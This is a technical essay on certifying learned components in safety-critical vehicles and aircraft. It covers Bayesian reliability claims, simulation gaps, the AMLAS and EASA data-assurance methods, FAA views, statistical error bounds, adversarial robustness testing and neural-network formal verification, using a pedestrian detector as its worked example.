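Rushby points out that *q* = 0.9 is not enough by itself. Engineers should still expect one in ten aircraft types to have faults, and passengers on that type will want to know how often it fails. Assessors therefore need to estimate *p* as well. Nobody can do this well, because experts rarely learn the true failure rate of very reliable software.

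Conservative Bayesian inference avoids that estimate. The assessors assert only what they can defend, here the value of *q*, and then use whichever prior belief about *p* makes the prediction worst. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the worst prior gives every faulty component the same value of *p*. After *r* demands without failure, the probability of surviving *n* more is then

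[*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^(*r*+*n*)] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*r*]

Suppose *q* is 0.9 and the component has handled 1,000 demands without failing. The assessors want to know whether it will handle another 1,000, and try different values of *p*.

| How often a faulty component fails | Its chance of passing the test | Predicted chance of 1,000 more successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 0.004% | above 99.99% |
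| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 97.5% |
| 1 in 1,400 | 49% | 97.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

The worst case is a component that fails about once in 1,400 demands, because a very bad component would have failed the test and a very good one is unlikely to fail soon afterwards. The assessors can therefore claim 97.4 per cent without knowing *p*, whereas an observer who started from ignorance could claim only 50 per cent.

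Assuming the most alarming value of *p* can make an assessment too optimistic. If faulty components failed on every demand, a single success would prove this one faultless. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that no prior is the worst for every question. An assessor who finds the worst prior for one prediction and reuses it for another will be too optimistic.

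Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the method to make a much larger claim, that with 95 per cent prior confidence, *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* likely. Strigini and Povyakalo's formula puts the worst-case probability of those further hours being failure-free at about 96 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for an observer who starts from ignorance. However, 95 of those 96 points come from the prior confidence, so over such a long period the prediction depends almost entirely on the case for *q*.

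Bloomfield and Rushby then spread the billion hours over the life of the aircraft type. Few aircraft fly in the first year, so engineers might need confidence for only 10⁵ hours, which 10⁴ hours of testing can support. The first year's record then supports confidence for a longer second period, and so on. They accept Koopman's objection that the earliest users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but reply that the risk is tolerable at every stage.

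Past successes are one source of evidence for *q*, but they accumulate slowly. If a development method has worked on all *n* of its previous products and the assessors know nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 95 per cent takes 18 successes. Strigini and Povyakalo add that the earlier products may have had faults that years of service and scrutiny did not reveal.

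Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software against its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents that did occur, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to flaws in the requirements. The long record of conventional avionics is therefore good evidence that the software meets its requirements, but weaker evidence that the requirements are right.

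A single failure undoes much of this because it proves that the component has a fault, and assessors who asserted only *q* have said nothing about how often a faulty component might fail. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the worst-case prediction then drops to zero and that no number of later successes can raise it. To claim anything, the assessors also need evidence that even a faulty component would probably fail very rarely.

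The same paper calculates how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. An assessor who treats every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to claim a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 without failure. In one conservative version, the assessor keeps only the total probability that this assumption gives to each of three broad ranges of failure probability, takes the worst case within them, and needs 46,861 demands. If one failure occurs during testing, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

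### Components that are expected to make mistakes

It is reasonable to hope that the brake controller described earlier has no dangerous fault, because reviewers can read its time-to-collision rule and check the code against it. The pedestrian detector, however, will miss some people even if its developers did everything right, so a realistic value of *q* is close to zero. The survival formula is then approximately (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the detector dangerously misses one pedestrian in 100,000, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100,000 encounters without a dangerous miss, and about a one in 20,000 chance of completing a million.

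The detector's developers could reply that a fault should count only if it leads to harm. Strigini and Povyakalo define faults in this way, and they also allow "quasi-fault-freeness", meaning that any remaining failures are extremely rare. Since a miss in a single picture rarely matters, the developers might claim to be 90 per cent sure that the detector misses a person for long enough to prevent braking less than once in a hundred million encounters. The mathematics accepts such a claim, but the developers still have to justify it, and as Rushby notes, they have only the training data to point to. Bloomfield and Rushby consequently expect random testing and similar methods to give very low confidence in learned components. (Tighter bounds on a classifier's error are a matter for measurement and proof.)

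*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) drops the assumption that a perfect component is possible and extends conservative inference to a classifier that makes two kinds of error. Its example is a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. If the log recorded four failures without their types, an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. The paper shows that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

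Even a detailed log is useful only if someone knows the right answer. When the monitor intervenes and the car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Assessors have to reconstruct it, often with a model of how the other road users would have moved. Salako and Muhammad do not include reconstruction errors in their mathematics. They also treat successive decisions as independent, which they call approximate at best. That assumption would be badly wrong for the pedestrian detector, whose misses come in runs, so testers should count encounters with pedestrians rather than individual pictures.

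The test encounters must also resemble those in service. Suppose the detector misses one person in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 by night. If one test encounter in a hundred is at night, testers will measure about 2 misses per 100,000. A night-shift driver who has half of their encounters in the dark will experience about 50 per 100,000. Both figures are correct, but the test figure does not apply to that driver. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about ordinary software, whose reliability varies greatly from one user to another.

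*CUBICS* (2026) gives a learned component a separate failure probability for each situation and updates it with test and field data. This would expose the detector's weakness at night, but it also divides the data into smaller groups. To show the same low failure rate *p* in each of fifty situations from test results alone, developers need about 3/*p* failure-free encounters in every one.

### Simulated and accelerated tests

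If real driving is too slow, engineers can run the tests on a computer. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing at normal speed. A system that acts only once a day would need about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubted that many systems would benefit from faster testing, because slower systems usually do more work per input and testers must also check every answer.

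Computers have become far faster since then. Three billion hours of driving at thirty pictures a second comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ pictures. If one machine could generate and check a thousand pictures a second, ten thousand machines would finish in about a year. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubts were now about the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether each answer is right. They also denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability that anyone can demonstrate, although others often credit them with a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

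A simulator makes the oracle easier to provide because it placed the pedestrian in the scene and so has the right answer for every picture. But the pictures may not look enough like real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. A detector may pass in simulation and fail on the road, or fail in simulation because of a graphical oddity that doesn't occur on real streets. The survey finds that researchers in different fields use "fidelity", "realism" and "validity" inconsistently, so a claim that a simulator is realistic may be weak evidence that its test results hold on the road.

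*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured the gap between simulation and reality by repeating the same tests in four ways. A small model car with a camera and a depth sensor had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles on indoor tracks. The first set of tests ran entirely in simulation. In the second, the real car moved while its driving software received simulated images. In the third, the software received the car's real camera and depth images with virtual obstacles inserted. In the fourth, everything was real.

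Pure simulation understated how much the car's behaviour varied in reality. Using the physical car made its movements more realistic but did not fix the problem with the images, and the mixed images came closest to the real tests. Some failures appeared in one kind of test but not in another. Differences in what the sensors detected affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. This is bad news for the pedestrian detector, because its only job is to interpret images. But we can't infer much from a model car in a laboratory about how far simulation would differ from reality for a full-size car in rain, so the experiment can't supply a correction factor.

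Engineers could measure the gap between their simulator and real driving by comparing the two. But to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, they would have to show that situations which the detector passes in simulation and fails in reality occur less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by comparison alone would take about as many hours of real driving as the simulator was meant to save. They could drive fewer hours only if they had independent reasons to trust the simulator, such as a well-tested physical model of how the camera responds to glare. Even then, they would need to know that the simulated streets include the unusual people and objects that make the detector fail.

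Simulation is much better at finding failures than at showing that there are none. If the detector misses a simulated child in a yellow raincoat, engineers can put a dummy in the same coat on a test track and see whether the car brakes. If the detector misses the dummy too, that is evidence against it even if the simulator is crude.

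## What evidence is needed about the data and the training?

Training data, like tests, cover only the situations that someone thought to include. If nobody collected pictures of people in wheelchairs, the pedestrian detector may miss them, and a reviewer will find nothing wrong in its code. A reviewer can notice an omission in a written specification, but not in a million pictures. When data replace the specification, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), developers need a written statement of what the data must contain and evidence that the data contain it.

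Leaving the requirements implicit in the data is convenient, since developers can collect examples of pedestrians without having to define one. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, warn that this is a poor basis for safety, because dangerous events are rare and the developers must still show that the system can cope with them. AMLAS, their method from the University of York, has six stages:

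1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into requirements that they can measure on a trained model.
3. **Data.** They state what the data must be like, collect the data and check them.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models and choose one.
5. **Verification.** Testers try the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen.
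6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model and check that the system still meets its safety requirements.

Each stage also produces a written argument for how its evidence supports the safety claim. A bad result at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

### From a hazard to a number

One hazard for the car with the automatic brake is that it approaches a person on a crossing without braking. During scoping, engineers work out how the detector could contribute to this hazard. If a radar could also trigger the brakes, they could set a less demanding requirement for the detector. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the resulting requirement is that when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions. The same requirement would apply to a rule base, because at this stage it does not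 depend on the technology.

The second stage adds numerical requirements. In the same example, the model must detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locate them to within 5 pixels of their actual position, whatever their pose and across the range of lighting the car will encounter.

The guidance does not derive these figures. If one pixel covers 5 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres from the car, an error of 5 pixels is 25 centimetres, which is probably small enough to tell a person on the kerb from a person in the road.

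The accuracy figure is more troublesome, because detectors with the same accuracy can differ greatly in safety. At 60 km/h, the car takes 1.5 seconds to go from 50 metres to 25 metres from a person, where the brake controller has to act. The camera takes 45 pictures in that time. A detector that misses every person in a random 7 per cent of pictures will almost certainly find everyone in time. If it instead misses the same 7 per cent of people in all 45 pictures, the car will fail to brake for one person in fourteen. Both detectors have an accuracy of 0.93. A detector that never reports anybody also has an accuracy of 0.93 if 93 per cent of the pictures are empty and the developers count those as correct answers.

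Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. They also want requirements to reflect how much harm an error could cause, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph. For the detector, a better requirement would limit the share of people it misses for so long that the vehicle cannot brake in time.

Engineers can catch a weak requirement before they train anything. AMLAS suggests expert review, or simulating a system that meets the stated requirements. For example, if a simulated car's detector met a required detection rate of 0.93 but missed the same 7 per cent of people every time, the collisions would show that the required rate was too low.

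### What the pictures must contain

The third stage turns the model's requirements into requirements on the data. AMLAS lists four properties the data should have. The first three examples below come from the guidance, and the fourth applies the same idea to the detector.

| Property | What the developers must show | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the conditions of use | The camera's position is representative of its position on the car |
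| Completeness | The data cover the operating domain | Pictures from all times of day, in sun, cloud, headlights and street lighting |
| Accuracy | The labels are right | Annotators mark each pedestrian at the point nearest the road |
| Balance | No important group is too small | Enough children and wheelchair users to measure how often the detector misses each |

EASA's 2024 concept paper adds that developers should know where the data came from, trace them through every processing step, and protect them against corruption. It also separates the component's operating domain from the whole system's. The component's domain has extra parameters, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration, and may have narrower limits. For example, a car might operate at night with a detector that has evidence only for daylight, but another part of the car would then have to find pedestrians after dark.

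Completeness quickly becomes expensive. Hawkins and colleagues consider a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign. They divide the day into seven periods, the weather into seven types, and the hidden portion of the sign into eight levels, which gives

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

A systematic check of the data might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The developers must then fill the gap or explain why it does not matter. The guidance accepts that most practical systems will always have some gaps. Adding one more dimension with five values would raise the total number of combinations to 84,280.

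A single picture of each combination is also weak evidence. By the 3/*p* rule, ruling out an error rate of 7 per cent in one combination takes about 43 pictures without an error, and doing so for every combination takes more than 700,000. The check covers only the listed dimensions, so a table of lighting, distance and pose could be full without including anyone in a wheelchair.

Labels need their own evidence of accuracy. If annotators place their marks up to 5 pixels from the true position, a test against those marks cannot show that the detector is accurate to 5 pixels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which the labels first came from a majority vote of three specialists. When the same specialists instead settled their disagreements by adjudication, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors.

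A data set can look large and varied but still be unbalanced. The guidance cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, which was reported to be very accurate. Of the patients in its training data, 93.6 per cent were men, although hospitals would use it for women too. Including equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not have corrected the imbalance between men and women.

### Keeping the test separate

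The detector could do well on its training data just by memorizing them, so EASA expects three independent data sets: one for training, one for comparing versions during development (the validation set), and one for the final test. It expects strict independence for more critical components but may accept some overlap for the least critical.

Even if the test and training sets contain different pictures, the pictures can be too alike for the sets to be independent. A camera that takes thirty pictures a second records about 150 of a person who needs five seconds to cross the road. If developers assign a random fifth of all pictures to the test set, about 30 of these will end up there, almost identical to the 120 in the training set. A detector that had memorised this person would pass on those 30. Developers should at least keep all pictures from an encounter in the same set, and preferably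 all pictures from a street.

Under AMLAS, developers also don't see the final set, which is called verification data. If the developers learned that the detector had missed a child in a yellow raincoat, they could add that picture to the training data. The detector would then pass the same test without getting better with unusual clothing in general.

Unlike the developers, the people who gather the verification data are trying to make the model fail in realistic ways. Hawkins and colleagues describe a foggy, rainy, icy road, with the car's headlights on full beam and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. This combination lies within the operating domain, but data that represent normal driving are unlikely to include it.

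Some pictures, such as one of a young child running in front of a fast car, are too dangerous to collect. Developers can alter existing pictures or simulate new ones, but they have to justify the difference from reality. Under AMLAS, they should record such decisions in a log.

### Learning assurance and the second V

During training, developers try different network designs and settings, and must avoid overfitting, where a model does well on its development data but badly on new data. They record their main choices in a second log, including the score below which they discard a detection. When a test fails, they have no faulty line of code to repair, so if most failures occur in bright sunlight, for instance, the guidance suggests going back to collect more pictures in those conditions.

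EASA calls all this work learning assurance. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it consists of planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise sufficiently to new inputs from the operating domain, and be sufficiently robust to disturbed or unusual inputs.

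Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA draws the development of a learned component as a W, which has two Vs side by side:

- **The first V** runs down from the component's requirements through data collection to training, and up through verification of the trained model.
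- **The second V** runs down to the implementation of that model on the target hardware, and up through verification of the implemented model and its integration into the system.

The second V is necessary because engineers change the model after it passes the first set of tests and before it goes into the vehicle. Developers train the model on powerful computers with specialised software. The car or aircraft has a smaller computer, so engineers convert the model to run on it, often by storing the weights less precisely.

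A single neuron shows how this can matter. Suppose it has weights of 0.514 and −0.496, a constant of −0.1 and two inputs of 10. On the training computer, its output is

max(0, 5.14 − 4.96 − 0.1) = 0.08

If the car's chip keeps only two decimal places, the weights become 0.51 and −0.50:

max(0, 5.1 − 5.0 − 0.1) = 0

Converting a trained model can switch off a neuron. Most such changes will cancel out or make no difference, but a few could lower a pedestrian's score enough that the software discards the box marking that person. Overall accuracy might not reveal this, because the original and converted models could each miss 100 people in a test without missing the same 100. Engineers should therefore compare the two models picture by picture.

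Speed can change too. If the chip takes a tenth of a second per picture, the detector processes ten pictures a second instead of thirty, and has 15 chances to find the person at the crossing instead of 45. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers cannot test a timing requirement with the model alone.

*CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a maker of learned avionics, treats preserving performance guarantees during this move as a fundamental requirement. Ordinary software verification would not be enough, since a program can carry out the rounded calculation perfectly even if the rounding has broken those guarantees. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to assess whether the two models match once the software and hardware items are working together, because checking the items individually cannot establish this.

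### Can anyone measure completeness?

Learning assurance requires developers to show that their data are complete and representative. Complete data cover the whole operating domain, and representative data contain each kind of case about as often as it occurs in use. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, partly to find out how developers could show this. LNE (the French national metrology laboratory), Airbus Protect, and the software company Numalis carried out the research.

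The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that affect data completeness and representativeness, and cites more than 80 references. The researchers tried methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones whose contents they knew well, and then applied the most promising methods to three aviation tasks.

| Task | Target for the model | What the data methods gave |
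|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | No more than 10% of words wrong | Nothing useful from numerical representations of the speech |
| Finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | Some information, which experts had to interpret |
| Avoiding collisions between a drone and other aircraft (ACAS Xu) | Reproduce an existing set of look-up tables | Some information, which experts had to interpret |

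The researchers called the results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods. Ideally, a method would have isolated the effect of each factor, but none could do so for even a few. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the information from all the methods as "fuzzy". The methods help an expert to organise an assessment, but a developer cannot use one to show, for example, that a data set is 98 per cent complete.

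Almost no tools exist for measuring the completeness of data, so the consortium had to build indicators from more general measures, such as the similarity between samples. Better tools would only partly solve the problem because, as the consortium explains, an objective estimate of completeness requires knowing the true extent and distribution of whatever the data describe. The look-up tables for ACAS Xu supply much of that knowledge, since they already contain the answers that the network has to reproduce, but no such table exists for pedestrians. Completeness is therefore easiest to measure when developers already have something close to a full specification, which is also when they least need to measure it.

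The two properties can also conflict. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair. A representative set of 10,000 pedestrians contains ten wheelchair users, which is probably too few to learn from, so the developers add hundreds more. The set is now more useful for training but no longer reflects the proportion of wheelchair users on the street. An average over either version of the set can hide a much higher miss rate among wheelchair users, just as a mostly daytime test hid the detector's weakness at night. The consortium makes a similar point about its own targets, noting that a model with 95 per cent accuracy may or may not be acceptable, depending on which cases it gets wrong.

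The consortium advises developers to start from the operating domain to work out what data to collect, and then to use the trained model's errors to find what they overlooked. Its six-step procedure includes another performance check after implementation, and developers may have to return to the design if performance has dropped sharply. The consortium considers classification tasks reasonably well covered by existing methods, but thinks others, such as transcription, need much more research.

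### Should regulators judge the process or the product?

If the evidence about data is this imprecise, a regulator might prefer to concentrate on the finished component, as the FAA is inclined to do. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324/ARP6983, the draft international standard for learned components in aviation, focuses more on how developers made a model than on what the deployed model does.

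The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. These are how close the outputs are to the expected ones, how the system behaves inside and outside its operating domain, how much error is expected in use, how much statistical confidence there is in the output, how sensitive the system is to small changes in the input, and how complete the data is.

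In the presentation *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, FAA specialist Pham (2025) argues that verification should not depend on how a developer builds a part, because system engineers decide what the part must do without regard to how it will be built. An industry speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* adds that pilots care whether a function works and alerts them when it fails, not whether it contains a neural network.

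A team can follow every step of the training procedure, keep perfect records and still produce a poor detector. Training also usually starts from random weights, so the same procedure and data can produce networks that make different mistakes. Only tests of the installed network apply to the network passengers will depend on.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) was still a draft when its committee presented it to the FAA in August 2025. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. It argued that the standard's process is not enough on its own. Engineers must still analyse the hazards, and they set requirements for performance and data quality at the system level. The amount of evidence depends on the effect of a failure. The first issue goes no higher than level C and excludes components that keep learning in service.

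Tests of the product cannot reveal what the data omitted. The slide presentation *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that structural coverage cannot detect missing requirements or insufficient data. The same is true of accuracy if the test data have the same gap as the training data. Suppose developers photograph 100,000 pedestrians, none in a wheelchair, and reserve 20,000 of the photographs for testing. The detector may find 99.5 per cent of the pedestrians in the test photographs and cope well with noise and blur, but these results would not show whether it can detect someone in a wheelchair. A reviewer can discover the omission only by comparing the data with an independent account of who uses the streets.

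The FAA's list already allows for this, since completeness is a property of the data, not the network. EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training tools and to concentrate on the frozen model. The two regulators therefore disagree less than the dispute suggests. The remaining question is the value of the intermediate records, which document how the developers trained the model and chose among the candidates.

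An assessor needs the developers' records to know whether the final model was tested on data that had not been used to choose it. Suppose developers train 1,000 candidates, each of which truly misses 2 per cent of pedestrians, and test them all on the same 1,000 people. A typical candidate will miss about 20. If their errors are unrelated, the best scorer will almost certainly miss fewer than 10, and the developers could report an error rate below 1 per cent. A test on new people would expose the mistake. The FAA could avoid relying on the records by collecting its own pictures, but it would then have to decide which people and conditions to include.

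## What can be measured or proved about the trained component?

If the test pictures played no part in development, engineers can easily use the test result to calculate an upper limit on the detector's average error under the test conditions, whatever the training records contain. But a critical system can fail because of one unusual person, so engineers have also looked for evidence in the network itself by attacking it, proving properties of it, and studying its confidence scores and the reasons for its outputs.

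### A limit on the error rate

Suppose the detector gets some fraction of *n* independent test pictures wrong. Its true error rate in service may be higher, because the test pictures happened to be easy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the test understates the true rate by more than a margin *m* is at most e^(−2*nm*²). Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for *m* gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − *d*:

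true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/*d*) / (2*n*))

For 10,000 pictures and *d* = 0.01, ln(1/*d*) is about 4.6 and the margin is √(4.6 / 20,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. If the detector got 2 per cent of the pictures wrong, assessors can be 99 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3.5 per cent.

| Test pictures | Margin at 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15 percentage points |
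| 10,000 | 1.5 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.15 percentage points |
| 230 million | 0.01 percentage points (one in ten thousand) |

The formula holds for every error rate, so it is too cautious when errors are rare. For 200 errors in 10,000 pictures, an exact calculation gives a limit of about 2.4 per cent instead of 3.5. If the detector makes no errors, the rule for failure-free testing applies, and 46,000 pictures are enough to rule out an error rate of one in ten thousand.

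Small test sets are weak evidence of a low error rate. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that finds airport signs in pictures from an aircraft's camera, and required it to detect 95 per cent of them. They had about 150 simulated test pictures and 50 real ones. Even if each real picture showed one sign and the network found all 50, an error rate of nearly 9 per cent would still be possible at 99 per cent confidence. This kind of calculation no longer strictly applies to the simulated test, because they used its results to guide development, adding simulated pictures until the network did well enough on it. Such evidence may be acceptable for their level D version, which reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them. The same network would need much stronger evidence for another version they describe, at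 level B or A, which would help to steer an aircraft without a pilot.

### When service differs from the test

The formula assumes that the test pictures are a random sample of what the detector will receive in service. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA review of assurance methods, points out that nobody knows the true distribution of these inputs, so the test set has to stand in for it.

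*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a GE study for the FAA, examined networks that estimate an aircraft's sideways position and heading on a runway from a camera on its wing. The pictures came from a flight simulator. Each network was trained on about 45,000 pictures, either from one time of day or type of weather or from all of them together, and each test used about 6,600 pictures. The figures are squared errors, so lower is better.

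| Trained on | Tested in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning network's error is about 45 times as large at night as in the morning, and no number of morning test pictures would have revealed this. Training on all four conditions helps a great deal, but the error at night is still at least four times the error in any other condition. The average error over all the test pictures is about 6.4, which is too high for the day and too low for the night.

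### Why limits based on the network are looser

Developers can't use the formula to calculate a limit from the training pictures, because the training algorithm chose weights that do well on exactly those pictures. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates on one test set causes a milder form of the same problem. Developers can correct for this with a limit that holds for all *N* candidates at once, which replaces ln(1/*d*) with ln(*N*/*d*). For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 pictures, the margin grows from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points, which developers can probably accept.

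Training, however, chooses among all the networks that the weights could describe. A network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so ln *N* is about 5.5 million. With a million training pictures, the margin is √(5.5 million / 2 million), or roughly 170 percentage points. This limit is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the margin to 1.5 points would take about 12 billion pictures. Researchers have found tighter limits, for instance by using the fact that many trained networks can be compressed, but a separate test set usually gives a much better limit, which does not depend on the network's size.

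### Attacking a small network

A detector can have a low average error and still stop detecting a pedestrian when a few pixels change. Agogino and colleagues call a model robust if it maintains its intended behaviour when its input varies within stated bounds. They make an exception for inputs at the boundary between two classes, where a small variation should change the output.

The simplest robustness test adds noise, blur or glare to the test pictures and counts how many people the detector loses. Random changes seldom find the worst case, though, so testers also use the weights to look for it. Take a network with two neurons that scores a picture of two pixels, with brightnesses *x* and *y*:

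*h₁* = max(0, 2*x* − *y*)

*h₂* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 0.7)

score = *h₁* − *h₂*

For a picture with *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.3, *h₁* is 0.7, *h₂* is 0.1 and the score is 0.6. Suppose the software discards any detection that scores below 0.15, and that noise can change each pixel by up to 0.1. Near this picture, darkening the first pixel or brightening the second lowers the score, so an attacker moves to *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0.4. The score there is 0.3, and the software keeps the detection. For a real network, testers repeat such steps many times from many starting points, because the direction that lowers the score most changes along the way.

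A successful attack proves that the network has a weakness, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker searched badly. Attacks on single pixels also miss many changes that matter outdoors. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give brightness, saturation and scaling as examples. They favour a statistical method that one of them helped to develop for simulated landings. It runs more tests where failures seem likely, then weights the results by how common those conditions are in service. For the pedestrian detector, testers could make half of all simulated encounters happen at night instead of one in a hundred. They would see far more night-time misses and give each one a weight of one fiftieth in the estimate. This method needs far fewer runs, but the estimate still depends on the simulator and on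 the assumed share of night driving.

### Proving a limit

Formal verification replaces the search with a calculation that covers every allowed input. In the two-neuron network, *x* ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and *y* from 0.2 to 0.4. The smallest value of *h₁* is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the largest value of *h₂* is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for all of the infinitely many pictures in this range.

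That proof is valid, but it falls short of the 0.15 that the software needs. The calculation combined the worst case for *h₁*, which requires *x* to be 0.4, with the worst case for *h₂*, which requires *x* to be 0.6, and *x* cannot have both values at once. The verifier can reduce this error by splitting the range of *x* in two and repeating the calculation for each half.

| Range of *x* | *h₁* is at least | *h₂* is at most | Score is at least |
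|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every picture belongs to one half or the other, so the score is always at least 0.2 and the software never discards the detection. The attack had already produced a score of 0.3, so the true minimum is between 0.2 and 0.3.

Splitting takes much more computation in a larger network. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes on its sum, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers have to rule out most of these in large groups. The best current tools also track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which excludes many of the impossible combinations that plain intervals allow.

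### From ACAS Xu to 138 million weights

The best-known early result came in 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the two aircraft and produces a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The researchers wrote ten properties the networks should satisfy. For example, if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict".

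These networks are now a standard test for verification tools. In the 2026 verification competition, tools checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

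The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems, some with much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu.

| Network | Number of weights | What the tools tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Sensible advisories over whole ranges of encounters |
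| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of full brightness |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label if the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label if between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This result supersedes the 2023 complaint by Durand and colleagues that formal verifiers could handle only small networks of a simple type. However, the entrants proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include in the main track, so the result does not mean that engineers can verify 94 per cent of practical networks.

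Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier, trained to allow proofs, that labelled 83.5 per cent of small test photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, a verifier also proved that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4 per cent correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3 per cent, partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14 per cent of the photographs, up from 7 per cent. When the allowed change rose to 8/255, a network trained for that range labelled only 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent.

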